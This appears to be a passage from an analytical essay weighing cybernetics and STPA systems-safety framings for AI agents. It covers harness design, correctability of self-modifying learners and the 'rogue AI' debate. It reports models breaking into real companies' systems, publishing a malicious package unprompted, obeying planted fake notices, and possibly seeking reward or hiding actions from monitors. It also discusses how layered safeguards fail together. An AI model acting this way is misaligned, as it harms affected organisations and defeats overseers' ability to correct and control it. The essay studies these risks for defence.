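Their most specific advice is for coding agents that ignore test results. After a failed test, the harness should reject any edit that doesn't include a diagnosis identifying the failing test, its cause and the planned fix. They also recommend a simple program that scans the agent's recent actions for repetition. They think this offers the most benefit for the effort of all their proposals because it requires no change to the model.

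Both ideas are sensible and take little effort to try. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of harnesses offers some support, since the harness that checked the agent's work and detected repeated actions solved 1.5 to 9 percentage points more tasks than the next best. But that harness added several features at once, so it is unclear which ones helped. A cleaner test would run one model on the same tasks, with the same token budget, with and without the forced diagnosis.

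One objection Wang and colleagues answer is that larger models will solve these problems without any theory. They reply that a larger model is a better policy, whereas cybernetics concerns the system in which the policy operates. The harness results support that distinction. But better models can also remove the fault that the system was meant to correct. In one trading test, GPT-4o mini failed to return to its assigned goal, but GPT-5.1 returned to it after taking over the same failed run.

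The paper answers the objection that cybernetics is too philosophical by arguing that it yields specific recommendations that could turn out to be wrong, and a common language for discussing failures. The diagnosis rule meets that standard, but some of the other recommendations don't, because they depend on thresholds the paper doesn't define. The paper also tests none of these recommendations.

The remaining objection is that none of this is new. Wang and colleagues agree that many existing practices already fit cybernetics, but they count this in the theory's favour because, they argue, it explains why those practices work. This reply is less convincing, because nearly every working agent acts, observes and adjusts, so nearly every successful practice will look cybernetic in hindsight. The theory would be more convincing if it predicted which of two plausible harnesses would do better before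 anyone had run them.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi had a similar doubt in the 1990s. The notebook entry *Cybernetics* describes the field as a science that "seems to have dissolved into the others". Control works differently in animals, machines and societies, which mostly share only "feedback" and the need for an information channel, and particular fields had already absorbed those ideas. Shalizi's example is a book on how nerve cells carry information. People would once have hailed it as a masterwork of biological cybernetics, but it now counts as good neuroscience. Shalizi concluded that the burden of proof was on the optimists.

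In August 2021 Shalizi added that this had been "a little harsh". He had assumed that people already used ideas such as the need for a working feedback channel wherever they were useful, which turned out to be too optimistic.

Shalizi seems right both times. Wang and colleagues haven't met the burden of proof for a new science, because the theorems they cite rarely apply to an agent and their best advice doesn't depend on the theorems. Yet when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit its broken exercise, a fault in the harness made the command fail. Somebody could have prevented this failure without any theorem by checking that each channel worked.

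One of their conclusions could mislead a developer. They describe training on human feedback as second-order regulation, in which a reward model governs the policy. They infer that the reward model's accuracy is the "binding constraint" on improvement, so improving it will probably help more than scaling the policy. The bottle factory is a counterexample, because its reward was perfect but its training situations were too narrow to separate profit from output. Anthropic's training comparison also suggests that the choice of tasks matters, since more tasks about appropriate limits led to less biased reasoning.

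### Agents that change how they learn

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) see AI safety's inheritance from cybernetics as a limitation. They trace today's dominant approach to AI safety to the idea, in Wiener's *Cybernetics*, of reducing the deviation between a system's output and a reference. In their account, reinforcement learning from human feedback continues this idea by training a model until its behaviour matches what people approve of. They accept that this works for a model that stays fixed, but not that it works for one that can change how it learns.

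The lineage is doubtful. The evidence offered for its first link is a single citation of Wiener's 1948 book. Reinforcement learning owes more to Klopf, who broke with the homeostatic tradition. Training on human feedback maximises a predicted preference score rather than holding a variable at a set point. A resemblance between the two approaches doesn't show that one descended from the other. The early cyberneticists also didn't limit themselves to fixed machines. Ashby's homeostat changed its own connections when they failed, and Wiener's 1960 article describes the brain as relying on "its capacity to modify itself into a new machine".

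But their argument about self-modification doesn't need the history. A behavioural test examines only the current policy, so if the agent can rewrite its own learning process, passing the test is little evidence that people will be able to correct it later. Suppose a learner responds to two signals, task reward and human correction, and each change it makes to itself halves the weight on correction. After ten changes, that weight is about a thousandth of its original value. The learner may behave the same on every familiar test, but a correction that once took ten examples now takes about 10,000. This could happen without any hostility from the learner, because corrections tend to lower the reward.

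Wang, Dorchen and Jin want agents to have **teachability**, which means that after any permitted sequence of changes to itself, an agent can still take in new human information and apply it generally. With ten possible changes at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences, too many to test. They therefore propose a gate that accepts a change only if it preserves both performance and teachability, and they stress that the gate must be somewhere the agent can't rewrite it.

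Wang, Dorchen and Jin's experiment adds little to their argument. On an artificial classification task, they trained one learner to a fixed budget and another to 2.4 times that budget, reaching 91.7% and 91.5% accuracy. Both then received the same small correction, which raised accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points for the first learner and 0.44 for the second. The reported spread was more than 0.3 points in each case, so the difference could easily be noise. The second learner also only trained for longer, and neither modified itself. The researchers call the study a toy and don't treat it as validation.

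Anthropic's replays are better evidence that corrections can become less effective, even though the model's weights didn't change. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 much less often once the model had acted for a few turns after it. Self-modification in the fuller sense could also happen indirectly, if a company lets a coding agent write the software that trains the agent's successor.

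The paper's most useful proposal is a routine test in which the developer applies a standard batch of corrections to the model after each update and measures how much its behaviour changes. Developers could start doing this now, and it would detect a loss of correctability whatever the cause.

A high score would also carry a risk, because someone who steals a model's weights or plants comments in a codebase is trying to teach the model too. Saebo and colleagues found that coding agents stopped following their instructions when they read fake compliance notices. Wang, Dorchen and Jin answer six objections, but none concerns a hostile teacher, so a developer would need to measure separately who can change the model's behaviour and how.

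### Thermostats, genies and plots

The psychologist Steven Pinker credits Wiener with using feedback and control to explain purposes and goals, which had seemed mysterious. The usual example is the thermostat. People use it to reassure, because a regulator does a limited job and then stops, and to dismiss, because a thermostat is only a mechanism.

The reassuring version fails in two ways. A program that maximises its chance of having reached a bounded target can keep using resources to become more certain that it has. A model can also be given a bounded target and fail to regulate towards it. The models in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's study, for example, consumed far too much of something that they only had to keep near a set level.

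The thermostat is more useful as a source of tests. An experimenter can change an agent's goal in the middle of a task, like turning a thermostat's dial, and see whether the agent follows the new goal. The experimenter can also push the agent off course and see whether it comes back. Menon and colleagues changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's goal and found that without its reasoning mode it kept pursuing the old one.

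Arthur Samuel, who wrote the best-known early draughts program, made the dismissive argument in *Science* four months after Wiener's 1960 article. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel later called an earlier Wiener paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a "level-headed assessment" on the whole. He contrasted it with the 1960 article because Wiener had earlier seen no great harm in the development of computers.

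Samuel was right that there is no magic in a program that can beat its programmer, since every move follows from the code and the record of games. But such a program still makes moves that its programmer couldn't have chosen. Control depends on whether people can foresee and stop what a machine does, and a machine doesn't need a will to act in ways they can't foresee or stop. Mythos 5, for example, published a malicious software package without being told to.

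A newer dispute concerns the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word treats software as a person and obscures more important issues, though it takes the incidents seriously. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) argues that researchers should pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to the social and technical structures in which people deploy AI.

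In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that the idea of a rogue AI combines two incompatible traits, an intelligence general enough to overpower humanity and an inability to see that the literal reading of a command has become absurd. A chess engine can be literal because its goal is fixed and every position it meets is legal. A person whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense. They think a truly general intelligence would do the same.

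Archer and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story from the inside and never find the story itself absurd. In their view, giving a model tools or a body doesn't change this. So they saw the limits of AI's generality, rather than a machine in revolt, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

"Plot extender" describes the Mythos 5 break-in well. The model continued a story in which everything was a simulation, while fresh copies without that story classified most of the same tool outputs as signs of a real system. But this also shows that the model could interpret the evidence when its own history didn't interfere. Another of Anthropic's models quit a broken exercise in every replay once its instructions allowed it to. In a simulated hacking scenario, the newer Opus 5 took severely harmful actions far less often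 than Mythos 5. If one sentence in a prompt or one new release can change the behaviour this much, the behaviour probably doesn't reflect a fixed limit on what language models can do.

The supposed contradiction also depends on defining general intelligence to include questioning an instruction when it stops making sense. Under that definition, a mindlessly literal general intelligence is impossible, but an agent could cause the same harm without being literal. An accountant who embezzles understands what the employer wants. A model could likewise understand its user and still aim for what it expects a grader to accept. Archer and Suhendra give a good reason not to infer such an aim from a break-in alone, but they don't give a reason to stop testing for it.

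Whichever side is right, a company that has just had a break-in should disconnect its agents and tighten their permissions. The dispute matters more for training, because more practice at recognising real systems is the remedy if the agent misread its situation, but could leave the cause unaddressed if the agent was seeking reward.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Bareis and colleagues want people to look at the structures around a machine, and safety engineers have a developed method for studying them. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that safety is a problem of control, not only of parts that fail. One example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, where the safety devices worked as designed.

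Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming a reactor with ethylbenzene. Scientists had once shown that ethylbenzene didn't react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene and the catalyst reacted and produced gas. A protection system then closed the gas discharge to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas in the reactor. The operators thought the reactor was starting up too slowly and had no display showing how fast the temperature was rising, so they added more heat.

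In Leveson's model, every controller, whether a person, a program or a regulator, acts on a belief about the process it controls and updates that belief from feedback. Accidents can follow when the belief is wrong, or when the feedback is missing, false or late. The method for finding such problems in advance is **STPA**, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
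2. Draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to leave it out, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each of these unsafe actions could come about.

Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies compare STPA with older methods, and considers one from a fertiliser plant the best. An expert team using HAZOP, a method that looks for deviations from intended conditions, produced 436 actions before the plant opened but missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second expert team, which knew nothing about the fire, then applied STPA to the same design. The researchers concluded that both methods found useful things and that some causes had received too little attention in the HAZOP analysis. The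 result is encouraging, but it comes from one plant, and Leveson developed STPA.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They assembled the example from public documents and assumed that the company already had monitoring, code review and restricted access. They still found several problems:

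- An order to shut down an agent can come too late even if everybody does their job, because a warning waits in a queue or the decision needs several approvals. They mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, in which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions.
- The published frameworks give somebody the power to expand an agent's deployment, but don't name anyone with the power to reduce it.
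- A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to check whether the code fits the explanation, and may not judge the code independently.
- Safeguards can weaken together, because the same pressure to work faster loosens the permissions, the review and the monitoring.

The last problem can be worse than it sounds. Suppose a harmful change has to get past four safeguards, and each independently misses one in ten. One harmful change in 10,000 gets through. If each safeguard instead misses one in five, 16 in 10,000 get through. If all four also miss the same changes, because the same policy shaped them, 2,000 in 10,000 get through.

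A test of the model alone would find none of this. The warning about late intervention was also well timed. Carlucci and colleagues published it in June 2026, the month before Anthropic disclosed the first break-ins. But the problem was easy to predict, since Wiener had already done so in 1960. Carlucci and colleagues' scenario didn't include a practice network accidentally connected to the internet, or an agent that mistook real companies for simulated ones.

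Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that a duty without an owner in public documents may have one inside the company, that other analysts might draw the diagram differently, and that nobody has confirmed that these problems occur in practice. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which adds another risk. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports sent out with unresolved errors.

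A harder problem is that an AI agent, unlike a catalyst in a chemical plant, could in principle interfere at any level of the structure meant to control it, for instance by tampering with logs or influencing regulators. *Engineering a safer world*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this point while recommending Leveson's approach. One of the three methods Carlucci and colleagues used assumes that nobody is trying to evade the controls.

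Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, state that their version doesn't address alignment and doesn't fully cover groups of agents or self-improving systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether Leveson's model is useful for AI systems at all. An engineer using STPA can list "the agent hides what it did" as a scenario and, as a result, add a log that the agent can't edit. But the engineer can't use STPA to estimate how likely an agent is to hide anything, so experiments on the model are still necessary.

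STPA can also produce rules for software to enforce. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to derive limits on where data may go and the order in which an agent may use its tools, so that less depends on a user clicking "approve". Order matters because, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns, a system can block unsafe single actions and still leave the whole task unsafe. Copying a customer's file into a shared folder may be harmless, and so may making a folder public, but doing one after the other exposes the file. A rule about sequences would prevent this if somebody anticipated that sequence.

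### Decisions that a framing changes

A developer can judge each of these framings by whether it leads to a better choice than the developer would have made without it.

| Decision | Framing | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly monitors must report | Human control as feedback | Improves | It compares the time people need to stop an agent with the time the agent needs to do harm |
| Whether the reward is right | A purpose put into the machine | Improves | It directs attention to the gap between a score and what people want |
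| Whether a good reward is enough | A purpose put into the machine | Worsens | Training can produce an aim that nobody put in |
| Whether to demand a diagnosis after a failed test | A cybernetic science of agents | Leaves unchanged | The idea is sensible without the theory, and only a trial can show whether it works |
| Whether an agent may revise its goal after repeated failure | Ashby's two feedback loops | Worsens | The homeostat changed its method and kept its limits |
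| Whether to test each new version for correctability | Teachability | Improves | Ordinary behavioural tests don't measure it |
| Whether to replace training on human feedback | Its supposed descent from Wiener | Leaves unchanged | Where a method came from doesn't determine how well it works |
| How to test whether an agent keeps to its goal | The thermostat | Improves | It suggests changing the goal or disturbing the agent during a task |
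| Whether a bounded goal makes an agent safe | The thermostat | Worsens | An agent can have a bounded goal and fail to regulate towards it |
| Whether to test for reward-seeking after an incident | "Only a mechanism" or "not rogue" | Worsens | Either phrase can end the inquiry before anyone has tested the model |
| Who can reduce or stop a deployment | STPA and related methods | Improves | They expose duties that have no named owner |
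| How likely a model is to deceive its monitors | STPA and related methods | Leaves unchanged | They can list the scenario but not estimate its probability |
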